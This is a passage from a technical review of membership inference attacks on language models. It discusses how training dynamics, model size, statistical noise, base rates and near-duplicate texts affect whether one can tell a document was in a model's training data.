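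They chose recent members because a model predicts a text better shortly after training on it than much later. If they had drawn members from all the text the model had processed so far, the average member would have been about 500 steps old at the first snapshot and nearly 50,000 steps old at the last, so attack success could have fallen through forgetting alone.

Attack success started near chance, rose quickly over the next few thousand training steps, and then declined gradually, except on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where it stayed near chance throughout. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model at first predicts all text badly, including text it has trained on, then overfits for a while because it has seen little data for its size, and generalises better as it trains on more.

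The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of the decline. Pythia's learning rate rises during a warm-up period and then falls for the rest of the run, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* reports that the immediate effect of training on a text follows the same pattern. Members at the late snapshots therefore had a smaller immediate effect on the weights, regardless of the amount of data. The learning rate is less likely to explain the difference between Hubble's two corpus sizes, because that comparison uses finished models and texts inserted throughout training.

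### More epochs and fewer duplicates

To test the effect of repeated passes, Duan and colleagues used models from Datablations, a collection that other researchers had trained to study the effects of scarce data. The models had 2.8 billion parameters, and each was trained on 55 billion tokens in total from C4, a corpus of web text. Some made one pass over their data, and others made up to 14 passes over a smaller portion. Members came from C4's training set and non-members from its validation set. Attack success rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

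Because the total was fixed, the model with 14 epochs had only about 4 billion distinct tokens to learn from. The experiment therefore increases repetition and reduces the amount of distinct text, and both changes should strengthen the trace. Results were mixed for SILO, a model whose total training data grew with the number of epochs. On Hacker News, attack success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and on a set of mathematics problems it fell from the start. Duan and colleagues point out that both sources made up only a small part of SILO's training data, and suspect that the model, which is fairly small, came to fit the larger sources better and these two worse.

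Deduplicating the training data should weaken a document's trace by removing copies. Duan and colleagues ran the reference attack on the two 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, one trained on the full Pile and the other on the deduplicated version. On Wikipedia, the AUC was 0.639 for the full-Pile model and 0.579 for the deduplicated one. On biomedical papers, it was 0.582 and 0.559. Wikipedia may show the larger drop because the full Pile includes it three times. On general web pages, the AUC was slightly higher for the deduplicated model, at 0.582 compared with 0.567.

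### Larger models keep more

With the deduplicated Pile, the AUC of the reference attack on Wikipedia rises with model size, from 0.504 at 70 million parameters to 0.544 at 1.4 billion and 0.579 at 12 billion. The AUC of the plain loss attack rises only from 0.503 to 0.516. Wei and colleagues likewise found that their 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts after fewer copies than their 1-billion-parameter model did.

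*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* measures the trace more directly, though only as an average over groups of texts. It compares how the model's predictions changed on a group of training texts with how they changed on validation texts over the same period. Suppose the average loss on the training texts falls from 2.50 just before the model trains on them to 2.40 at a later snapshot, while the loss on the validation texts falls from 2.50 to 2.45. General improvement accounts for 0.05 of the drop, and the remaining 0.05 is the average trace. In its experiments, which used about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences, larger Pythia models had stronger traces that lasted longer. The method detected no lasting trace in the 70-million-parameter model.

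### Forgetting

In the same measurements, every group of texts had some immediate effect on the model, but many groups had no detectable effect by the end of the first epoch. The groups from the last part of the epoch left the strongest traces. The study's proposed explanation is again the learning rate, since the large steps early in training overwrite more of what the model has just learned than the small steps at the end do.

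Duan and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the model fixed at step 99,000 and varied the age of the members. Attacks did slightly better on the most recent members, and success fell and then levelled off as the members got older. Wei and colleagues controlled when text was inserted into the training data, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The finished model hadn't memorised the text when all the insertions came in the first quarter of training. Insertions confined to the last quarter led to more memorisation than insertions spread over the whole run.

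Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this recency effect in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They compared the probability a model gives each training text with that text's position in the training order. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, individual texts scattered widely, but over many texts, later ones clearly tended to have higher probabilities. A separately trained model, with its data in a different order, showed almost no such trend.

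Models can also forget earlier training data, so two similar documents may leave different traces if one came early in training and the other came late. An outsider testing a single document usually cannot tell when it appeared in training.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and no sequence helps to predict another. If the trained model lets them encode the data in fewer bits, the saving must come from memorisation.

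As the number of sequences increased, the total saving grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text also memorised until they reached roughly this capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less about individual texts and learned more about general patterns.

This gives a rough upper limit on the average trace. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. An equal share for a 200-token document would be about 0.4 bits. In the units of the loss, the average trace could be at most about 0.0013 per token, even if the model stored only memorised text. For Pythia-12B, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.1.

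Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula for how well the loss attack should work. They measure success by F1, which combines the attack's precision with the share of members it catches, and which is 0.5 for guessing in their tests:

F1 = ½ · (1 + c₁ · σ(c₂ · (D/C + c₃)))

Here D is the size of the training data, C is the model's capacity, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The fitted constants are c₁ = 1.34, c₂ = −0.034 and c₃ = −33.14. (The published formula has C/D, but with these constants that would give a perfect score for an infinite dataset. Only D/C gives the decline to 0.5 that they describe.)

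They tested the formula by training larger models on datasets chosen to give particular scores.

| Parameters | Training texts | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.980 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.657 |
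| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.534 |

The formula fits well at both ends of the curve but misses by up to nine points in the middle, where the curve is steepest. If these texts had 64 tokens each, as in the other text experiments, the attack was already close to guessing at about seven training tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues say contemporary models train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, where the formula gives 0.5. It also gives 0.5 for Pythia-12B, which trained on only about 25.

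That prediction applies to the loss attack on an average text from a corpus without duplicates. It may slightly underestimate the attack's performance. The Hubble model in the first table had about 62 tokens per parameter, and the loss attack still reached an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54 on texts with a single copy.

### Why attacks do better after fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a developer further trains a pre-trained model on a much smaller set of texts, often for several epochs. Each text is one of thousands and comes at the end of training. The attacker may also have an unusually good reference model, the same model before fine-tuning.

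In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic educational texts and compared its losses with those of the original model. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token on members and 0.331 on held-out texts from the same source. Most of the improvement on members therefore came from learning the subject and style, and only the difference of 0.062 came from membership. This difference is still almost 50 times the limit calculated above for the model with 15 trillion training tokens.

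The largest improvements were on terms common to the whole subject, and they were about as frequent in non-members as in members. A few of these tokens can dominate a text's average, so Chen and colleagues count how often the fine-tuned model does better, not by how much. They slide a window of w tokens along the text and record the share of positions where the fine-tuned model's total loss in the window is lower than the original model's. The score averages these shares over several window lengths.

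Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on six successive tokens by 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 in text A, and by −0.1, −0.2, 4.0, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.1 in text B. The average improvement is 0.13 for A and 0.53 for B, so B looks more like a member by that measure. With two-token windows, A gets the higher score, because the fine-tuned model does better in all five windows of A but in only two of the five in B.

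Across eleven datasets, the window attack had a mean AUC of 0.839 and identified 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The best of 13 older attacks had a mean AUC of 0.754 and identified 5.2%. The table gives the AUC on three of the datasets. The ratio attack compares the same two models as the window attack, but uses their average losses over the whole text.

| Attack | Khan Academy | Stanford | Stories |
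|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.568 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Min-K% | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.588 |
| Ratio to the original model's loss | 0.703 | 0.781 | 0.769 |
| Window attack | 0.837 | 0.854 | 0.808 |

A classifier that used only the words of the texts scored between 0.498 and 0.502 on these datasets, so the attacks weren't exploiting a difference in topic or style. However, even a text the model had trained on three times was hard to identify without the original model for comparison. Someone asking about pre-training data has no such earlier model.

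### Failed attacks don't show that nothing was memorised

A model may have memorised some texts even when attacks on it have an AUC near 0.5, because that figure describes a typical text and memorisation is very uneven. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that language models repeat some of their training texts word for word when given a suitable prompt. This happens more often when the model is larger, the text has more duplicates in the training data, or the prompt is longer.

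A model can also memorise text that isn't duplicated. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more deduplicated text than it had the capacity to memorise, yet it could still reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token. Texts with rare words were the most memorised. Although the corpus was mostly English, 17 of the 20 most memorised texts contained tokens from other languages.

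Reciting a text isn't always evidence of training on it, though. A model can give the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ because it has learned arithmetic. Morris and colleagues also found that with a large enough deduplicated dataset, their models completed training texts and unseen texts at almost the same rate. Hubble avoids this problem by choosing at random which texts to insert, so the texts left out show what the model can do without having trained on them. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a benchmark question measurably raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks, averaged over many questions.

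A text can leave a trace in a model even if the model doesn't reproduce it. In some of the small models that Morris and colleagues trained, the loss attack reached an F1 score of 0.97, although they couldn't extract any training texts.

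## How statistical noise hides the trace

A trace is harder to detect when membership scores vary more for other reasons. Texts differ in how hard they are to predict, which makes any single document difficult to judge. Researchers also test attacks on a limited number of texts, so an attack's measured success depends partly on which texts they sampled.

### Texts differ far more than training changes them

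Suppose the losses of texts from one source have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of them lie within 0.5 of the average. This figure is invented, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact value. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the storage limit in the previous section means that the average trace, the change in a text's loss from training on it, is at most 0.0013. The standard deviation is nearly 400 times this maximum. For Pythia-12B the maximum is about 0.1, still only a fifth of the standard deviation.

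The size of the trace varies from one example to another. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's losses under the models that trained on it with its losses under those that didn't. The gap was much wider for some images than for others.

### The two-curve model

A simple model shows how the trace and the noise together determine an attack's success. Reverse the sign of the loss, so that a higher score looks more like a member. Assume that the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves of equal spread, and that training moves the members' curve up by d standard deviations:

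d = average trace / standard deviation of the scores

In the same units, the difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The same formula is used in medical statistics, where *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives it for patients with and without a condition.

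To flag only 1% of non-members as members, the attacker sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the non-members' average. The share of members above that threshold is Φ(d − 2.33), where d is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, 3.09 replaces 2.33.

| AUC | d | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
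|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.6% | 0.18% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 5.7% | 0.94% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 10% |

At an AUC of 0.55, the attacker catches 16 members in 1,000, compared with 10 by guessing. Even at 0.70, the attacker catches only about 60 in 1,000.

### Where real scores depart from the model

*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that the two-curve model is theoretical and that real data don't follow it exactly, especially in small samples. The model is often roughly right about membership scores, but it can be badly wrong about the extreme scores, which matter most for confidently identifying members. In one test by Chen and colleagues on fine-tuned language models, two attacks had the same AUC of 0.592. The two-curve model predicts that each would catch 2.3% of members at a 1% false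 positive rate, but one caught 2.2% and the other only 0.8%.

Duan and colleagues found larger departures from the predicted detection rates, in both directions, when they attacked the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile. On Wikipedia, the reference attack had an AUC of 0.579 and should have caught 2.0% of members, but it caught 0.6%. On GitHub code, the zlib attack had an AUC of 0.690 and should have caught 5.2%, but it caught 17.4%. The GitHub result probably reflects the test set. Duan and colleagues had removed non-members that shared most of their wording with the training data, and in code this removes most of the typical files.

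Such departures occur partly because raw scores often don't form bell curves. Carlini and colleagues found that a classifier's probabilities for the correct label, p, cluster near 0 and 1, and that the loss isn't bell-shaped either. They instead use log(p/(1 − p)), which is close to a bell curve for each image. Rescaling every score this way wouldn't change the AUC of an attack with a single threshold, because the examples stay in the same order.

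An attack's performance also depends on how much the trace varies between examples. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) ran Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack on overfitted CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack had an AUC of 0.765 and identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is about five times the share it would identify at the same AUC if member and non-member scores followed bell curves of equal width, probably because a minority of images leave traces far larger than the average.

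### What calibration changes

Calibration reduces the spread of the scores without making the trace any larger. Suppose the attacker subtracts a reference model's loss. If the two models' losses have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ across texts, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

The table uses a standard deviation of 0.5 and a trace of 0.05, and assumes that the reference model didn't train on the texts in question.

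| Correlation between the models' losses | Standard deviation of the score | d | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.528 | 1.3% |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.638 | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.563 | 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.528 | 1.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.524 | 1.2% |

The reference model's losses must correlate very closely with the target's to be of much use. At a correlation of 0.5, the reference adds as much noise as it removes, and below that the attacker would do better without it.

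Calibration made a large difference in an experiment by Carlini and colleagues. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, into a million sentences and trained a small GPT-2 model on half of them for 20 epochs. The plain loss attack was right 50.0% of the time, the same as chance. Three attacks that corrected for each sentence's difficulty were right about 65% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, these three attacks identified 1.0% to 1.4% of members, close to the 1.1% that the two-curve model predicts for that accuracy.

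*On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) recommends averaging over several reference models trained on similar data. This cancels much of the noise that each reference model adds, but not the noise in the target model, whose loss on a text also depends on chance events in its own training run, such as the order of the data.

Subtracting the reference models' loss can also discard useful information. If a classifier fits nearly all its training examples, a high loss is good evidence that an example is a non-member. But the reference models may also have a high loss on that example, and subtracting it makes the example look ordinary. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) found this on CIFAR-10, where non-members with medium or large losses overlapped more with members after calibration than before. A high loss is much weaker evidence of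 non-membership for a language model after one epoch, since the model predicts many of its training texts badly.

### Why most accusations can be wrong at a low false positive rate

The share of accusations that are correct, or the precision, depends on how many of the candidates are members to begin with. If that share is π, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take 10,000 documents, of which 100 are members, and an attack with an AUC of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 1%. The attacker correctly flags about 6 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 5% of the accusations are right. If half the documents were members, about 85% would be.

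| AUC | Precision if 1 in 100 is a member | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.2% | 12% | 55% |
| 0.55 | 1.6% | 15% | 61% |
| 0.70 | 5.4% | 39% | 85% |

A stricter threshold helps less than we might expect. With an AUC of 0.70 and 1 member per 100 documents, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision, the share of accusations that are correct, to only about 9%. Reaching 95% would require a threshold about ten standard deviations above the non-members' average, and practically no document, member or non-member, would score that high.

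*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that a pool in which only a small fraction of candidates are members is more realistic than the usual even split. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that well-known papers commit a base-rate error when they infer serious privacy risks from precision measured on balanced test sets. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate still doesn't account for how rare members are. Carlini and colleagues prefer those two rates because neither depends on the share of members, which is often unknown. Readers can use both rates to calculate the precision for whatever share they think plausible.

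For a language model, that share depends on the kind of document. A widely copied web article may well be in the training data, while an unpublished manuscript probably isn't. If the article's owner already put the chance at 90% based on what they knew about web scraping, a positive result from the attack with an AUC of 0.70 would raise it to 98%, so most of their confidence would come from that prior knowledge.

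These calculations also assume that the attacker achieves the false positive rate they aim for. Jebreel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and set the threshold using only shadow models, as a real attacker would have to. The actual rate averaged 0.033%. Precision averaged 98% when half the candidates were members and 67% when 1 in 100 was. The attack caught only about 0.2% of members.

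Thresholds for language models are also hard to transfer. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found that the threshold that best balanced the two error rates on Pythia models changed with the type of text and model size. It sometimes differed between samples of the same type of text.

### How far luck can move a measured AUC

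If an attack is useless, members and non-members have the same distribution of scores and the true AUC is 0.5. The measured AUC will still vary from one test set to another. With n members and m non-members, its standard error is

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

as *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) explains. About 95% of test sets give a value within two standard errors of 0.5. The table shows the highest value in that range, along with the average result for the best of 20 useless attacks whose errors are independent.

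| Texts of each kind | Standard error | Top of the range for guessing | Average best of 20 useless attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.580 | 0.576 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.508 | 0.508 |

For each source in the Pile, Duan and colleagues used 1,000 texts from the training data and 1,000 from outside it, so an AUC of up to about 0.525 on one source can't be distinguished from guessing. They also averaged their results over 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are test sets redrawn from the same texts. Bootstrapping helps estimate how uncertain a result is, but it can't correct for an unlucky original choice of texts.

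The formula assumes that the two groups' scores have the same distribution, but an AUC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) derives the standard error without that assumption. In an extreme example, each member is equally likely to score above every non-member or below every non-member. The AUC is 0.5, but with 1,000 texts of each kind the standard error is 0.016 instead of the formula's 0.013.

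The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is even noisier. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack with a true AUC of 0.52 should catch about 12 members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 10 by guessing. Chance typically moves that count by four or five. Duan and colleagues found that the advantage of larger models was visible in the AUC but disappeared on this measure.

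A larger test set makes a small effect easier to detect. Duan and colleagues tested the loss attack on the 12-billion-parameter model with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from the whole Pile, and measured an AUC of 0.513. That is more than three standard errors above 0.5, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But an attack with that AUC is still barely better than guessing whether a single document was in the training data.

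### Picking the best of many attacks

A useless attack has a 2.5% chance of scoring above 0.525 on 1,000 texts of each kind. If researchers try 20 useless attacks with independent errors, the chance that at least one scores that high is 40%. With 100 texts of each kind, the best of the 20 scores 0.576 on average, which looks like a modest success.

Real attacks mostly use the same token probabilities, so their errors are correlated and 20 attacks amount to fewer than 20 independent tries. But researchers also choose among settings, such as the value of k, the reference model or the number of texts in a prefix. Reporting the best setting's score on the texts used to choose it inflates the result in the same way. To avoid this, researchers can choose the attack and its settings on one set of texts and measure its success on another.

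Chen, Han and Miyao examined how much results depend on the choice of test set. They ran each of 11 methods 4,860 times on six Pythia models, varying the type of text, its length, how they selected it and the random seed. Some test sets had as few as 100 texts of each kind. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52, and most newer methods did no better than simple baselines such as the plain loss. But every method had some results above 0.55.

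| Method | Results above 0.55, out of 4,860 | Highest AUC | With the smallest model | With the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 110 | 0.585 | 13 | 30 |
| Reference model | 70 | 0.572 | 12 | 11 |
| Min-K%++ | 410 | 0.631 | 8 | 173 |
| ReCaLL | 127 | 0.806 | 14 | 33 |

A researcher who had tested only ReCaLL on only its best test set would have reported an AUC of 0.806. Chen, Han and Miyao suggest that exceptional test sets like this one help explain why earlier papers reported success and later ones didn't. The methods also tended to succeed on different test sets, so another choice of texts could have made a different method score highest.

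Luck doesn't explain all of these results. With 100 texts of each kind, an attack that does no better than guessing would exceed 0.55 about one time in nine, but it would do so equally often for small and large models. The count for Min-K%++ rises from 8 with the smallest model to 173 with the largest, which suggests that the attack detects a real difference in some test sets. The count for the reference attack hardly changes with model size, so peculiarities of a few test sets may account for it.

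The same problem arises with a single document. Suppose its owner runs ten attacks, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and reports whichever one gives a positive result. If the attacks' errors are independent, the chance of a false accusation is almost 10%.

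## Why the line between member and non-member is blurred

The calculations so far assume that every text clearly either was or wasn't in the training data. The standard definition counts only exact matches, so Duan and colleagues treat a text as a member of a language model's training data if it appears there word for word, as an unbroken string. This definition often fits ordinary documents poorly, for example when a newspaper asks whether a model was trained on one of its reports, or a programmer asks the same about a file of code.

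| Case | Verdict | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| The developer collected a blog that quotes the report in full, but not the newspaper's website | Member | The developer never copied the newspaper's page |
| The newspaper tests one paragraph of a longer report that the model trained on | Member | The same paragraph may also appear in a press release |
| The programmer tests the standard licence header at the top of the file | Member | Thousands of other files begin with the same header |
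| The model trained on an earlier version of the report that differs by one word | Non-member | The model may have learned everything else in the report |
| The model trained on another outlet's paraphrase of the report | Non-member | The paraphrase may contain every fact in the report |

Licence headers are a common example of text that blurs the line between member and non-member. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports many licences and other boilerplate among the training texts that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could continue word for word. Excerpts are another common example, and many of the members in Duan and colleagues' tests are excerpts.

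### How much wording unseen texts share with the training data

Duan and colleagues measured how much of a non-member's wording the model had trained on anyway. For a text of m words, the n-gram overlap is

overlap(x) = (number of n-word sequences in x that also occur in the training data) / (m − n + 1)

A text's n-gram overlap is the share of its n-word sequences that also occur in the training data. A ten-word sentence has four sequences of seven words, so if only one of them occurs in the training data, its 7-gram overlap is 25%. The matches can come from different documents, so even a text with 100% overlap may be a non-member.

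They compared held-out texts from the Pile with its whole training set. The average 7-gram overlaps were as follows.

| Source | Average 7-gram overlap |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% |
| Scientific papers | 39.3% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 41.0% |
| Court opinions | 62.3% |
| Mathematics problems | 72.8% |
| GitHub code | 76.9% |

(A later passage in the paper gives 39.3% for Wikipedia, but this is probably a mistake, since two other places give that figure for scientific papers.) Much of the overlap comes from stock phrases, quotations and the conventions of a field, and removing duplicate documents doesn't remove these.

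### What happens when the overlapping texts are removed

A model that has trained on many of the phrases in a non-member text should predict that text better, which makes it look more like a member. Duan and colleagues tested this on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile. They drew new non-members with a 7-gram overlap of at most 20% and reran the attacks. The table gives the AUC before and after this filter.

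| Source | Loss | Zlib | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 → 0.666 | 0.524 → 0.631 | 0.579 → 0.677 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 → 0.878 | 0.690 → 0.908 | 0.559 → 0.615 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.506 → 0.780 | 0.506 → 0.772 | 0.559 → 0.595 |
| Scientific papers | 0.527 → 0.787 | 0.521 → 0.780 | 0.555 → 0.715 |
| Web pages | 0.516 → 0.574 | 0.517 → 0.560 | 0.582 → 0.644 |

One explanation is that the filter removes ambiguous cases. On this view, the attacks can recognise members, but the usual test counts it as an error when they flag a non-member text whose pieces mostly appear in the training data.

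The other explanation is that the filter selects unusual non-members. The average GitHub file has an overlap of 77%, so a file below 20% is unlike most code and would be hard for any model to predict. Duan and colleagues filtered only the non-members. Because the Pile was split at random, a typical member shares about as much wording with the other training documents as a typical held-out text does. The filtered test therefore compares ordinary members with unusual non-members, and a model could predict the members better even if it retained nothing from those particular documents.

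The reference attack gains less on code and biomedical papers, which fits this second explanation. Duan and colleagues suggest that the remaining non-members are also outliers for the reference model, so subtracting its loss cancels much of the difference. But this evidence is inconclusive, because the reference model, StableLM, had also trained on the Pile and would have learned the same phrases. A better test would also filter the members by their overlap with other training documents and check whether the attacks still did well.

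Duan and colleagues say they do not recommend the filter for building test sets, because it departs from the standard membership game. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that the choice of non-members changes the result. The same caution applies to newer benchmarks with overlap filters and to test sets that separate members from non-members by date, since later texts also tend to have lower overlap.

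### Near-copies that attacks classify as non-members

Duan and colleagues also edited members and checked whether the attacks still flagged them as members. They set each attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. The table shows the share of edited members flagged. For the first row, they replaced one token with a random one. For the second, they used altered copies like those in the neighbourhood attack, and for the third, they used paraphrases by GPT-4.

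| Edit | Loss, scientific papers | Loss, Wikipedia | Reference, scientific papers | Reference, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random token | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 5% plausible tokens | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Paraphrase | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

In every case, the attacks flagged the near-copies less often than texts the model had never trained on. This result is surprisingly strong for changing a single token, because even a token with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.05 to the average loss of a 250-token text. Average loss varies much more than that between texts, so we would expect some of the edited texts to stay below the threshold.

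*Range Membership Inference Attacks* (Tao and Shokri, 2024) gives a similar example, in which changing one word of a short news item lowered its membership score from 1.8 to 1.0.

Under the exact definition, "non-member" is the correct verdict on all of these texts, but it can badly mislead someone worried about leaked information. Duan and colleagues give the example of a product launch planned for the second quarter of 2025. A company that wants to keep the date secret doesn't care whether the model trained on its own memo or on a reworded copy. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect a model, doesn't automatically solve this problem, because the text being tested isn't a training record.

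The experiment doesn't rule out that training on a text slightly lowers the loss on its near-copies, because the edits themselves raise the loss and can hide the effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare edited members with non-members edited in the same way, or vary the training data while keeping the tested text fixed.

### Memorisation assembled from near-copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) generated artificial texts of 100 tokens and flipped a coin for each. If it landed heads, they added the text and several altered copies to the training data. Otherwise, they left them all out. They then continued training an existing model on this data and measured how well membership inference worked on the original texts.

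To measure the effect of the altered copies, the researchers repeated the training with exact copies and found how many gave the same AUC. A value of 0.65 means that each altered copy contributed about 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. The table gives results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model.

| Altered copy | Effect relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
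| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Three other small models gave similar results for replaced tokens. The effect depends much more on shared wording than on shared meaning. Copies with 15 random tokens, which often made the text nonsensical, contributed more (0.43) than any paraphrase. The paraphrases that contributed most also kept the most wording from the original. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning.

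Near-copies make membership harder to infer because some texts have many more of them than others. A near-copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced has 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy. If these effects add up, a non-member with two such near-copies in the training data gets the effect of 1.3 exact copies, while a member with no near-copies gets the effect of one. The non-member then looks more like a member than the actual member does.

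Deduplication doesn't remove all of these near-copies. Shilov and colleagues searched a sample of SlimPajama, a web corpus whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits. Some near-copies come from Wikipedia's articles on French communes, many of which follow the same template and differ only in the name and a few facts. Sequences repeated this often aren't typical of the corpus, but near-copies also occur elsewhere. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found in *Mosaic Memory* that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy within four token replacements.

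Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how often near-duplicates cause false positives. They ran 128 fine-tunings of Pythia-2.8B on news articles, varying whether the training data contained a given article, its near-duplicates, both or neither. They then ran a likelihood ratio attack with a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 1%. When the article was absent but a near-duplicate was present, the attack called the article a member 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-duplicates, the false positive rate was 1% to 2%.

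The tested articles were natural text, without artificial edits that could have raised their loss and hidden the effect. Deduplication helped little. After removing articles that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences and retraining, Liu, Liu and colleagues used a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, but still found rates of 92% to 99% among the remaining groups of near-duplicates. At the same threshold, the rate was only 10% for paraphrases with almost no shared wording.

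These rates come from fine-tuned models, where a text leaves a much stronger trace than it does after pre-training. An attack that barely detects exact copies in pre-training data wouldn't flag nearly every text that has a near-duplicate there. But the results of Shilov and colleagues suggest that a near-copy can leave a good part of the trace an exact copy leaves.

### Other definitions of membership

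A common alternative definition counts a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that no value of n works well. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete from the first 25 tokens. They then removed every exact copy of these sequences from the data and retrained the models from scratch, but the new models still completed up to 40% of them. They found near-duplicates in the data for every such sequence they investigated.

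Removing every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a collected sequence cut this to about 1%, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But a small n also makes nearly every text a member. If n is 7, a single shared phrase would be enough for a text to qualify, and about a third of the seven-word sequences in the average held-out Wikipedia text occur in the training data.

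The n-gram definition is also easy to evade. Changing every seventh word of a 200-word text leaves 86% of the words in place but no seven-word sequence intact. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a text corrupted in a similar way, none of which shared a long enough sequence with the original to count as a match. Some of the models could then complete the original word for word.

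Other proposals use a distance between texts. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, express the idea formally. A text x counts as a member if the training data contains some text x′ with

d(x, x′) ≤ r

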